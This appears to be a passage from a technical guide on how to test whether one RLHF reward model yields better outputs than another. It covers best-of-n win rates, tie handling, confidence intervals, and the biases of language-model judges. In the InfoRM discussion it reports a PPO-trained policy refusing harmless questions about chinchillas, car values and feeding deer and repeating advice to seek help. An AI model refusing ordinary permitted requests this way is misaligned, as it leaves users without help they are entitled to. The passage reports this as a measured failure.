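| Answers per prompt | Picks differ (shared pool) | Win rate (shared) | Prompts needed (shared) | Judgements needed (shared) | Win rate (separate pools) | Judgements needed (separate) |
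|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 51.0% | 2,350 | 280 | 50.8% | 28,000 |
| 4 | 21% | 51.8% | 1,200 | 260 | 51.6% | 7,600 |
| 16 | 34% | 53.1% | 680 | 230 | 52.9% | 2,400 |
| 64 | 43% | 54.2% | 480 | 210 | 53.9% | 1,300 |

With 16 answers, sharing the pool reduces the number of judgements to about a tenth. Increasing n makes the difference easier to detect, but a team that will use best-of-16 shouldn't test with best-of-64 just to get a clearer result. Stronger selection can expose errors that would never matter in the product.

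The test must be larger if the rater makes mistakes. If the rater chooses the wrong answer at random in 24.5% of comparisons, the error rate estimated for HH crowdworkers, the lead shrinks by about half. The team would then need about 2,600 prompts with 16 answers each, nearly four times as many prompts as before, and about 900 judgements.

Many published tests are much smaller. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* used 100 prompts for helpfulness and 100 for harmlessness. If every comparison has a winner, 100 prompts give an 80% chance of detecting a win rate of 64%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends at least 500 prompts and calls a win rate above 55% a meaningful improvement. That rule is reasonable for its intended use, comparing a trained policy with its starting point. But in a comparison of two similar reward models with separate pools, a true win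 rate of 53% would reach significance on 500 prompts only about 27% of the time.

### Ties

A rater may also call two different answers equally good. Zhang, Ton and colleagues compared policies on 200 HH prompts, and the share of ties ranged from 15.5% to 49% depending on the opponent. Their main method, AdvPO, which makes PPO more cautious where the reward model is uncertain, won 62 comparisons against ordinary PPO (31%), tied 98 (49%) and lost 40 (20%). Its win rate is 31% if ties count as losses, 55.5% if they count as half a win, and 60.8% if they are left out, so the figure means little unless the paper explains how it treats ties.

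Counting each tie as half a win is usually best, because leaving ties out can make a rare advantage look large. If two policies tie on 95% of prompts and the new one wins on 4% and loses on 1%, it wins 80% of the comparisons that aren't ties, but few users would notice the difference.

The choice doesn't affect significance, because McNemar's test uses only wins and losses. For AdvPO against PPO, $z$ is $22/\sqrt{102}$, or 2.2, which is just significant. By the same calculation, four of the eight comparisons on HH in that study are not significant, including a simpler method's lead over PPO of 33.5% to 27%.

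Raters differ a lot in how readily they call a tie. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026), two experts judged the same kind of comparison on 50 pairs of answers. One called 6% of them ties and the other 30%. Both preferred the new policy about half the time, but its lead was 10 percentage points with the first expert and 30 with the second. The team should therefore decide in advance whether raters may call ties, and give all raters the same instructions.

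### Confidence intervals and a threshold set in advance

To get more out of each prompt, the team can draw several pools of answers for it. The results for one prompt are not independent, though, so the team needs a standard error clustered by prompt. The simplest way to get one is to average within each prompt first. Let $y_i$ be the average result on prompt $i$, with 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss, and let $\bar{y}$ be the overall win rate. Then

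$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} (y_i - \bar{y})^2}{N(N-1)}}$$

With four pools for each of 500 prompts and a correlation of 0.2 between results on the same prompt, the 2,000 comparisons provide as much information as 1,250 independent ones. Prompts on which both models always pick the same answer stay in the calculation with $y_i = ½$, because dropping them would limit the estimated win rate to prompts on which the models disagree.

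Before judging starts, the team should also write down the smallest win rate that would justify switching. At a 52% win rate, the new model wins four more comparisons than it loses out of every 100. That may be enough if the new model costs the same to run, but probably isn't if it is four times as large. The team can compare the extra cost of running the new model with the cost of sampling a few more answers with the old one.

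Suppose the team chooses 52%. The team switches to the new model if the whole confidence interval lies above 52%. It keeps the old model if the whole interval lies below 52%, even if the new model's win rate is significantly above 50%. If the interval includes 52%, the test was too small to decide, and the team can collect more data if it has planned for that and corrected for testing the data twice.

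Ruling out a worthwhile gain takes a larger test than detecting the expected gain. If the two models are equally good and pick different answers on 34% of prompts, an 80% chance of excluding a 52% overall win rate requires about 1,700 prompts, with a perfect rater judging the roughly 570 where the answers differ. Safety needs its own threshold, because a small overall win doesn't make up for more harmful answers on the prompts that invite them.

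### If training runs are needed

For DPO, the team can have each reward model label the same pool of answers, as Frick and colleagues did, then train one policy on each set of labels with otherwise identical settings. For PPO, the team keeps the starting policy, training prompts, number of steps and answers per step the same for both reward models.

The distance from the starting policy is harder to control. With the same settings, a reward model whose scores are more spread out may move the policy further in the same number of steps, and a higher win rate could then reflect that extra movement rather than a better reward model. The team should therefore save versions of both policies during training and measure each version's KL divergence from the starting policy. Comparing versions with equal divergence shows which reward model improves the policy more for the same amount of change. The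 team should also compare the best version of each policy, because that is what users would get.

Both sides of a comparison should use the same rule to choose their best version. Pace and colleagues kept the version with the highest reward on validation prompts. This is convenient, but if overoptimisation has set in, the version with the highest reward will be one whose quality has already started to fall. Zhang, Ton and colleagues used this rule for ordinary PPO, but for AdvPO they also required that the reward model's uncertainty did not keep rising. Some of AdvPO's lead may therefore come from a better-timed choice of version. Choosing both versions with a small set of judged prompts, separate from the final test, avoids both problems.

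Each policy also depends on chance in training, so the team has to add the variance between runs to the variance from the choice of prompts, just as for accuracy. Suppose the standard deviation between runs is two points of win rate for both reward models. With one run each, training alone contributes a standard error of 2.8 points to the difference, too much to reliably detect an expected lead of three points. Detecting it 80% of the time would take at least seven runs per reward model, even with unlimited prompts. At two days per run, those 14 runs would take four weeks on a machine like the one Zhang, Ton and colleagues used. Two or three runs each are still useful, because they can expose a collapse and roughly show how much runs vary.

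### Published accuracy gains and win rates

Several papers report both an accuracy gain and a comparison of outputs. Pace and colleagues' work is the closest match to the running example, although the relevant figures are for summaries of Reddit posts rather than HH. Their method samples 64 answers per prompt, uses an existing preference model to pick the best and the worst, and adds this pair to the training data. It raised the reward model's accuracy from 70.9% to 72.5%.

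They then used each reward model to pick the best of 64 summaries and compared that pick with a single summary from the starting policy. On 1,000 prompts, the win rate, measured with their small preference model, rose from 85.2% to 90.4%. The difference is 3.6 standard errors even if we treat the two results as independent, so 1,000 prompts were enough to detect it.

The normal model predicts win rates of about 86% and 88% for these accuracies. The first figure is nearly right, but the actual improvement was more than twice the predicted one. This is probably because the new training pairs came from the policy, so the reward model improved more on the policy's answers than on the human-labelled test pairs. Another version of the method, which paired the best answer with a random one, lowered accuracy to 69.5% but had a win rate of 87.0%. That rise of 1.8 points is within the error, but the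 win rate didn't fall with accuracy.

We can trust these numbers only so far, because the judge agreed with human labels on only 71.3% of summary pairs. It was also trained on the same kind of labels as the reward models, so it may favor some of the same responses. Pace and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare the best PPO policies with each other, and the results were consistent with the win rates against the starting policy. Their method brought smaller gains on HH helpfulness, where the labels are noisier.

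*InfoRM* (2024) reports a large win rate with almost no gain in accuracy. Its reward model has an information bottleneck, a layer that discards features of the answer that don't help predict preferences. Accuracy on HH helpfulness rose from 73.62% to 73.72%, or about six test pairs. But when GPT-4 compared the PPO policies on HH helpfulness prompts, the one trained with the new reward model won 54.5% of the comparisons, tied 33.5% and lost 12.0%, a win rate of 71% if ties count as half a win.

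Much of this lead came from a failure of the old policy. In the published examples, the policy trained with the standard reward model refused to answer harmless questions about keeping chinchillas, the value of imported cars and feeding deer, and kept repeating the same advice about seeking help. With a KL penalty that kept it closer to its starting point, it answered the last two normally. The new model's win rate against this better opponent was 65%. A lead of that size would be significant on as few as 30 prompts, so the lack of a measurable accuracy gain didn't mean that the reward models were equivalent. Without several training runs, we can't tell how much of the remaining lead another run would reproduce.

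Fu and Xue report an accuracy gain close to the one in the running example, but theirs is much harder to interpret. They trained a reward model with several parallel subnetworks, then merged the subnetworks into one. On 500 HH helpfulness pairs, it scored 57.6%, compared with 55.0% for an ensemble that averages four reward models. These are means over three seeds with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.3 points, which don't include the error from using only 500 pairs. If the two models differ on 12% of pairs, that error is about 1.5 points and the gain is not significant.

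When GPT-4.1 nano compared the policies after PPO, it preferred the new one in 22.0% of comparisons and the ensemble's in 17.6%, with 60.4% ties. Counting ties as half, the new policy's win rate was 52.2%, about what we might expect from an accuracy gain of two or three points. But the lead would be statistically significant only with about 790 prompts or more. Also, the reward models in the PPO runs weren't the ones in the accuracy test, because Fu and Xue had trained them on a different dataset, AlpacaFarm. Another version of their model was also slightly more accurate than the ensemble on HH helpfulness (55.2%), yet its policy won only 11.8% of comparisons with the ensemble's and lost 17.1%.

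*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) has a similar mismatch. It reports a RewardBench gain from 68.2% to 72.8% with its largest training set, 400,000 preference pairs, but its main policy experiments used reward models trained on 20,000 or 80,000 pairs. The accuracy gain and the better policies may well have the same cause, but the experiments don't measure how policy quality depends on reward-model accuracy.

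Duan and colleagues improved a Skywork reward model from 93.1% to 93.6% on RewardBench, then used it to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the trained policy won 49.9% of Arena-Hard comparisons against the policy before training and lost 22.4%. Training with the original Skywork model might have produced the same lead, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the extra half point helped.

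| Source | Accuracy, old to new | What the win rate compares | Win rate, ties as half | Prompts needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace and colleagues | 70.9% to 72.5% (summaries) | Each reward model's best of 64 with one answer from the starting policy | 85.2% to 90.4% | about 300 |
| *InfoRM* | 73.62% to 73.72% (HH helpfulness) | PPO policies from the new and old reward models, the old one with a KL penalty | 65% | about 30 |
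| Fu and Xue | 55.0% to 57.6% (HH helpfulness) | PPO policies from the new reward model and an ensemble | 52% | about 790 |
| Duan and colleagues | 93.1% to 93.6% (RewardBench) | PPO policy from the new reward model with the untrained policy | 64% | about 40 |

The win rates in the table don't rise with the accuracy gains. None has an error bar for differences between training runs, and only the first two rows compare the old and new reward models whose accuracies they list. The team with the 0.70 and 0.72 models can avoid most of these problems by using best-of-16 on a shared pool, which needs no training runs and compares the two models the team has to choose between.

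## Setting up a language model as the judge

The shared-pool test produces a few hundred pairs of answers, and many teams use a language model to judge which answer in each pair is better. The judge can read thousands of pairs in an hour, but its choices depend on the model version, the wording of the instructions and the order of the answers. The new model's expected win rate is only about 53%, so any of these could hide its lead or create a false one.

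### How GPT-4 became the usual judge

Several groups were already using GPT-4 to compare chatbots when Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested the practice systematically in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with follow-ups in areas such as writing, coding and role-play, and had people and GPT-4 judge chatbots' answers. GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another, and it soon became the standard judge.

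AlpacaEval, from the same year, turned the idea into a leaderboard. The judge compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes the later version, in which GPT-4 Turbo is both the baseline and the judge. The judge gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities.

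*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, used GPT-4 as the judge on conversations from the HH test split that have a single user message. GPT-4 compared each policy's answer with the one the crowdworker had preferred. Much of the later work on HH uses some version of this test.

### Retired judges and old win rates

The DPO paper used gpt-4-0314, which OpenAI shut down on March 26, 2026. According to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI set October 23, 2026, as the last day for most other GPT-4 versions from 2023 and early 2024, and by November it no longer listed them among its upcoming shutdowns. Retired models aren't available through the standard service, though some customers may be able to pay for dedicated access.

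| Judge | Used in | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0314 | *Direct Preference Optimization* | March 26, 2026 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | AlpacaEval | March 26 or October 23, 2026, depending on the version |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Fu and Xue's comparison of PPO policies | October 23, 2026 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | the judges in PPE | January 14, 2027 |
| GPT-4.1 | Duan and colleagues' Arena-Hard comparison | January 14, 2027 |

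GPT-5 and o3 will shut down on December 11, 2026. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 models as replacements, such as GPT-6 Luna for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, from April 2026, still used a GPT-4-generation judge, although other work from 2026 used GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3 Pro. Most published measurements of judge bias also come from older models, so a team that uses a GPT-6 model as a judge has to measure that model's biases itself.

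Updating the judge to a new version can change a win rate even if the answers stay the same. Frick and colleagues report that, with the same prompt, the first version of Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with 62.6% of the human votes in PPE and the second with 65.7%. Suppose the new model's answers really are better on 60% of prompts. A judge that picks the better answer 80% of the time, with random errors, would report a win rate of 56%. One that is right 90% of the time would report 58%, so switching judges would look like a two-point improvement in the model.

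The team should therefore never compare a new win rate with one from a retired judge. It should save every answer it has judged so that a new judge can compare them again, and record the judge's exact version and full prompt. An open-weight judge avoids this problem because the team can keep a copy. In PPE, the open model Llama 3.1 70B was about two points behind GPT-4o in agreement with the human votes when each used its better prompt.

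### What to ask the judge

The judge can compare two answers directly or score each one separately. *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (2025) used separate scores, with GPT-4o adding points, up to five, as an answer met further criteria. Separate scoring is practical for ranking many systems, since 20 systems need only 20 sets of scores but form 190 pairs. But two answers from the same policy will often get the same whole-number score. Zheng and colleagues also warn that separate scores can miss subtle differences and may change more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes. Direct comparison is therefore better for two reward models that choose from the same pool of answers.

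The prompt also needs to state what makes one response better than another. In the DPO paper's prompt for HH, the only criterion is helpfulness. The judge writes one sentence comparing the two responses and then names A or B. Since the prompt doesn't mention harm, a response that helps with a dangerous request could beat a refusal.

Zhang and colleagues, who developed AdvPO, used a fuller prompt for HH. They instructed the judge to prefer the answer that follows the user's instructions better and is more helpful and harmless. Detail counts only if it stays on topic, and an answer should fit the conversation. For example, if the user is saying goodbye, the assistant should let the conversation end. The judge must ignore order, length and the assistants' names, and must not penalise an answer just because it was cut off. It gives a short explanation, then chooses A, B or a tie.

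They sent the unclear cases to human raters, whom they told to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness and to favour more comprehensive answers. The judge's prompt doesn't mention truthfulness or set any such priority, so the published win rates mix two standards. A team can avoid this by giving people and the judge the same criteria.

Wording alone can change how well a judge does. Frick and colleagues tested six judges on the human votes in PPE with two prompts, one from the Arena-Hard benchmark and one from AlpacaEval:

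| Judge | Agreement with votes, Arena-Hard prompt | Agreement with votes, AlpacaEval prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.7% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.3% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 66.5% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (second version) | 65.7% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.3% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 63.0% | 65.0% |

GPT-4o mini scored 3.5 points higher than Gemini 1.5 Flash with the first prompt and 2.3 points lower with the second, so neither prompt is best for every judge. The difference between prompts was much larger on mathematics problems with known solutions, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the correct answer 86% of the time with the Arena-Hard prompt and 63% with the other.

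Changing the prompt can reverse the result. The DPO paper used GPT-4 to compare summaries from DPO and PPO. When asked which summary covered the important points better, GPT-4 chose DPO's 47% of the time. When also asked to consider concision, it chose DPO's 54% of the time. People preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. The team should choose its prompt before it sees any results for the two reward models. If it tries five prompts and reports the one that favours the new model, it repeats the mistake of reporting the best of many training configurations.

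### Reasoning, ties and repeated verdicts

A judge usually does better if it reasons before it gives a verdict. Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 ten pairs of answers to mathematics questions, each in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases with the ordinary prompt, in 6 when it first worked through the problem, and in 3 when it also had a reference solution. GPT-4 could solve some of these problems alone but was misled by the answers it was judging.

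Reasoning also helps newer judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared ways to reduce bias in five judges, including Claude, GPT-4o and Llama. On LLMBar, a test with adversarial pairs in which the worse answer often looks better, reasoning before judging was the best single method for these three. It also raised Claude's accuracy on MT-Bench by 7.3 points.

The prompt should usually allow ties. A judge that must choose between two equally good answers will decide by something else, such as position or length. AlpacaEval solves this by using the judge's probabilities, so a near tie might count as 0.52 instead of a full win. Some hosted models don't provide these probabilities.

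A judge can also give different verdicts on the same pair if its output involves random sampling. Asking several times and averaging reduces this noise, but often not by much. Suppose that the judge picks the new model's answer 90% of the time on half the prompts and 10% of the time on the other half. The variance per prompt is then

$$\text{variance} = \underbrace{0.16}_{\text{between prompts}} + \underbrace{\frac{0.09}{k}}_{\text{repeated verdicts}}$$

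where $k$ is the number of verdicts per pair. Four verdicts instead of one reduce the standard error by 15%. Judging four times as many prompts once each costs the same number of calls and cuts it in half. Repetition is worthwhile mainly when prompts are scarce, and it doesn't remove a bias.

Combining several judges helps a little too. In PPE, the combined judges agreed with 68.6% of people's votes, compared with 67.7% for the best single judge. Different models probably make many of the same mistakes, and the votes are too noisy for any judge to match very closely.

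### Position

Zheng and colleagues measured position bias by having GPT-3.5 answer each MT-Bench question twice and showing judges each pair of answers in both orders. The two answers were of similar quality, so a fair judge should have had no systematic preference for either position. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for only 65% of the pairs. It chose whichever answer came first in 30% and whichever came second in 5%. An early Claude model favoured the first answer in 75% of the pairs, partly because it was biased towards the name "Assistant A".

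Three worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5% but made each call four times as expensive. Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a judge that always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent. Order still affects newer models' judgments. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tests judges that can also read images, found that some were much more sensitive to order than others.

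The usual remedy is to judge every pair in both orders and count inconsistent verdicts as ties. In the running example, the two reward models pick from a shared pool of 16 answers for each of 680 prompts and differ on about 230. The verdicts below are invented:

| | New model's answer wins when shown second | New model's answer loses when shown second |
|---|---|---|
| **Wins when shown first** | 95 | 60 |
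| **Loses when shown first** | 10 | 65 |

The new model wins 95 pairs in both orders and loses 65 in both. The other 70 are ties, as are the 450 prompts on which both reward models picked the same answer:

$$\text{win rate} = \frac{95 + \tfrac{1}{2}(70 + 450)}{680} = 52.2\%$$

The team would have measured 55.9% if it had always shown the new model's answer first, and 48.5% if it had always shown it second, in which case it would probably have kept the old model. The average of the two is again 52.2%. Showing each pair once in random order would give the same result on average with half the calls, but more noise.

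The lead of 30 pairs is significant, with a z-score of $30/\sqrt{160}$, or 2.4. But the 95% interval runs from 50.4% to 54.0%, which includes the team's 52% minimum for switching. The table also shows the position bias directly, since the judge chose the first position both times in 60 pairs and the second both times in only 10.

Swapping the order of the answers doesn't always make a judge more accurate. In *Judging the Judges*, it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on LLMBar by 11.1 points and two other judges' accuracy by about seven. One likely reason is that an inconsistent verdict becomes a tie, which can't match a label that names a winner. A tie counts as half a win in a win rate, so swapping does less damage there. But if a large share of the pairs are ties, the team needs a better judge or more prompts.

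GPT-4's verdicts on HH were contradictory so often that Zhang and colleagues had three people judge every pair on which GPT-4 was inconsistent or called a tie. They used the majority vote instead of leaving these pairs as ties.

### Length

To test whether judges reward padding, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the items, and inserted the reworded list before the original one. This added length but no information. GPT-3.5 and the early Claude model each preferred 21 of the 23 padded answers, and GPT-4 preferred two.

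In *Judging the Judges*, two Gemini models and Llama still favoured expanded answers, with bias scores of 0.24 to 0.44, where zero means no preference. GPT-4o was nearly neutral (−0.04) and Claude slightly favoured shorter answers (−0.12), so a correction that assumes every judge favours long answers would make Claude's verdicts worse. When the shorter answer was incomplete, every judge correctly chose the longer one at least 88% of the time. The team can run the padding test on its own judge with a few dozen of its policy's answers.

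Dubois and colleagues correct for length with a regression. They predict the probability that the judge prefers the tested model $m$ to the baseline $b$ on prompt $x$ as

$$P = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{quality}} + \underbrace{\phi \tanh\!\big(\Delta_{\text{length}}/s\big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{prompt}}\Big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The first term is the general difference between the models. In the second, $\Delta_{\text{length}}$ is the difference in length and $s$ its standard deviation, and the tanh function levels off, so that a very large difference counts only slightly more than a large one. The third term allows for prompts that are unusually hard for the baseline. After fitting the formula, they set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all prompts. The result estimates what the win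 rate would be if both models wrote answers of equal length.

Suppose the quality term is 0.1, $\phi$ is 0.5, and the new answers are one standard deviation longer than the old ones. If we ignore the prompt term, the judge would prefer the new answer 62% of the time. Without the length term, that would drop to 52.5%.

The correction makes AlpacaEval harder to manipulate. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when Dubois and colleagues told it to be concise and 64.3% when they told it to be as detailed as possible. After the correction, these figures were 41.9% and 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena also rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although with only 38 models the increase is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

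Length-controlled win rates can also mislead. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the regression behind them needs some answers from the tested model to be longer than the baseline's and some to be shorter. One model in that study wrote 1,883 more characters on average than it had before training. If that model's answers are nearly always longer than the baseline's, the data don't show how it would do at equal length.

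The correction can also remove differences that people care about. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) tested answers that GPT-4 had written under different instructions, and compared human win rates with those from a GPT-4 judge:

| Kind of answer | Human win rate | Judge | Judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
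| Written for higher quality | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The uncorrected figures are within about five points of the human ones, while the corrected figures are off by 7 to 24 points. People probably disliked the concise answers because the answers left out useful information, and the correction treats that loss as only a difference in length. To fix this, the paper compares each answer with a reference answer of similar length, which brought the judge within about one point of the human raters.

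The team should report both the raw and the length-controlled win rate. Both reward models choose from the same pool, so the new model's pick will be longer on some prompts and shorter on others, which gives the regression the variation in length it needs. If the new model's lead disappears after the length correction, somebody should read its longer picks and check whether the extra text is useful.

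### Style and the judge's own answers

Judges also respond to style. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists among their known biases a preference for a confident tone, even when the content is wrong. The team can test for style effects by having another model rewrite both answers in the same plain style, checking that the facts haven't changed, and running the judge again. It can also add a formatting term to the length regression.

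A judge's preference for its own answers is harder to measure, because a strong model's answers may really be better. Zheng and colleagues compared judges' verdicts with human votes and found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 percentage points higher than people did. For the early Claude model, the difference was 25 points. But both models favoured some others too, and the data were too limited to show whether they were biased towards themselves. In *MM-JudgeBias*, judges also tended to give higher scores to their own outputs.

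In the shared-pool test, one policy generates all the answers, so using a judge from the same model family as the policy should not directly bias the results toward either reward model's picks. The judge can still favour one reward model's picks if that model was trained on the judge's preferences.

### When the judge's relatives supplied the training data

Labels from language models are much cheaper than human labels, so a team might use them to extend the HH training set. If GPT-4.1 both labels the new pairs and judges the outputs, a win shows that the new reward model has learned GPT-4.1's preferences, which people may not share. The same problem affects the version of HH that Liu and colleagues relabelled with GPT-4. Higher accuracy on it and a higher win rate from a GPT judge are not independent evidence, since both may reflect GPT models' preferences.

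Li, Sun and colleagues (*Preference Leakage*, 2025) measured a closely related effect. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of a small model, which they call a student, on each set of answers. Each pair of students then answered the Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval prompts, and the models that had supplied the training answers judged the students' responses.

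Let $W_{i,j}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$, and $\bar{W}_i$ the average of the win rates that this student gets from the two judges. Then

$$\text{leakage score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{i,i} - \bar{W}_i}{\bar{W}_i} + \frac{W_{j,j} - \bar{W}_j}{\bar{W}_j}\right)$$

If GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the score is 20%. When the students are evenly matched, the score is the difference between the two judges' win rates, in percentage points.

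With Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for the pair GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and almost zero for GPT-4o and Llama. The score would also be zero if both judges were biased toward the same features, so this result doesn't prove that GPT-4o and Llama are unbiased. If they do share a bias, Llama might be a poor check on GPT-4o.

For GPT-4o and Gemini, Li and colleagues varied how closely the judge was related to the source of the training data, and how the student learned from it:

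| Judge and training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the training answers | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote them | 19.3–22.3% |
| A close relative of the judge wrote them (such as GPT-4o for GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| A distant relative wrote them (such as GPT-4o for GPT-3.5) | 2.8% |
| The judge only labelled preference pairs, used for DPO | 5.2% |
| The judge's answers appeared only as examples in the prompt | −2.7% |

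The DPO row is closest to the team's case, because the judge supplied labels instead of text. A score of 5.2% means that each judge gave its own student about 2.6 points more than the two judges gave it on average. That is nearly as large as the three-point lead the team expects from its new reward model. But the estimate comes from one pair of judges with one student each, and the −2.7% in the last row suggests that chance alone can produce scores of a few points.

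Mixing in human-written data reduced the leakage roughly in proportion, but the leakage did not disappear below any particular share of synthetic data. The effect was weakest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and stronger on subjective ones.

Asking the judge whether it recognises its student's answers doesn't help, because the three judges did little better than guessing. A small classifier trained to do this matched 82% of the answers to the right student. Style and formatting seem to explain much of the effect. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. They used Gemini 2.0 for this test because Gemini 1.5 was no longer available.

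They also tested remedies on pairs with human labels in which one answer came from a student of GPT-4. They measured error bias as how much more often the judge wrongly chose the student's answer than wrongly rejected it. The bias was 17.8 points with the ordinary prompt, 15.6 when the judge reasoned first, and 18.7 when the answers were paraphrased. Only a calibration method that adjusted the verdicts using held-out data reduced it substantially, to 7.3.

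### A second judge and human votes

The most practical protection against leakage is to add a second judge from another family, whose models neither wrote nor labelled training data for either reward model. This can be hard to verify for reward models built by others, because many developers don't publish their data. If both judges give the new model about the same win rate, leakage from the first judge probably doesn't explain the result.

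Human raters should decide the pairs on which the two judges disagree, without knowing which reward model picked which answer. If the judges disagree on 60 of the 230 pairs, three raters per pair would give 180 votes. The raters should also judge a random sample of the other 170 pairs, because both judges can make the same mistake.

The team should then count the votes separately by which answer the first judge chose. For example, it may have picked the new model's answer in 40 of the 60 disputed pairs and the old model's in 20. If people agree with it on 16 of the 40 but 14 of the 20, it is right 40% of the time when it favours the new model and 70% when it favours the old one. That difference is about 2.3 standard errors, which is good evidence that the judge overrates the new model's answers, at least on the pairs the judges dispute.

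## Checking the judge against people and correcting the result

If people vote on a random sample of pairs, the team can measure how often the judge agrees with them and correct the judge's win rate for its mistakes. But when two systems are as close as those in the running example, the corrected win rate can be less precise than one computed from the human votes alone.

### Agreement rate and Cohen's kappa

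The agreement rate is the share of items on which two raters choose the same answer. Some of this agreement is due to chance. If people prefer a strong system's answers to a weak system's 90% of the time, a judge that always picked the strong system without reading the answers would agree with people on 90% of the pairs.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

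$P_o$ is the observed agreement rate, and $P_e$ is the rate we would expect if both raters kept their usual frequencies but chose independently. In the example, $P_o$ and $P_e$ are both 0.9, so kappa is zero. If both raters choose each side half the time, $P_e$ is 0.5 and kappa is $2P_o - 1$. The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the HH crowdworkers would then correspond to a kappa of 0.26.

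A high correlation between a judge's scores and people's scores doesn't guarantee that they agree. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) had 54 language models score 1,994 answers against reference answers, giving each answer 0, ½ or 1 point. Three human experts scored each answer in the same way. The scores of 36 models had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average score, but only 27 of those models agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, or better. In one of the paper's illustrations, a judge that scores answers 0.3 points lower than people do has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa, which measures agreement, of only 0.45.

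The experts' average kappa with each other was 0.801, far higher than on HH, because checking an answer against a reference depends less on taste. A judge with a kappa of 0.3 would be poor at that task but about as good as a person at predicting HH labels. To tell whether a judge's agreement rate is good, we therefore need to know how well people agree with each other on the same items.

A judge can agree with people more often than people agree with each other. If people split 70 to 30 on every pair, two of them agree 58% of the time ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$), but a judge that always picks the majority's choice agrees with a random person 70% of the time. Its agreement is higher because it is more consistent than one person, though its choices are no better than the majority's.

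### Published agreement rates

Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people on more than 80% of the MT-Bench pairs for which both named a winner. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people about 66% of the time, and people agreed with each other about 63% of the time. Papers still cite the 80% result to justify using a judge, for example *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026), which compares systems that answer questions about meetings.

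In the same year, *Direct Preference Optimization* reported a human study on summaries of Reddit posts. When people compared DPO's summaries with PPO's, which were of similar quality, GPT-4 agreed with people 67% of the time, and people agreed with each other 65% of the time. In another comparison, where people preferred one side 83% of the time, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, and people agreed with each other 87% of the time.

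*Enabling Language Models to Implicitly Learn Self-Improvement* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the few direct measurements for HH. GPT-4 agreed with 71.5% of the labels on 128 helpfulness pairs, while a small DeBERTa reward model with 304 million parameters agreed with 69.1% on 1,000 pairs. With only 128 pairs, the margin of error for GPT-4 is about eight points, so these figures don't show that GPT-4 was the better judge. Reliably detecting a difference of 2.4 points would take several thousand pairs.

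| Comparison | Judge | Judge and people | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, ties left out (2023) | GPT-4 | over 80% | about the same |
| Summaries of similar quality (2023) | GPT-4 | 67% | 65% |
| Summaries of unequal quality (2023) | GPT-4 | 85% | 87% |
| HH helpfulness (2023) | GPT-4 | 71.5% | 63%, on other HH pairs |
| PPE human votes, ties left out (2024) | GPT-4o | 67.7% | – |

The rates differ mainly because they come from different kinds of comparisons. The MT-Bench and PPE figures both leave out ties, which removes many of the hardest pairs, so ties can't explain the gap between them. The MT-Bench answers came from models of very different strength, including some early and weak ones, while PPE used 20 of the most popular models of its time. Most of the people who judged MT-Bench answers were graduate students. The PPE voters had also written the prompts themselves, in more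 than 100 languages, so they knew what they wanted from an answer, which the judge had to infer from the prompt.

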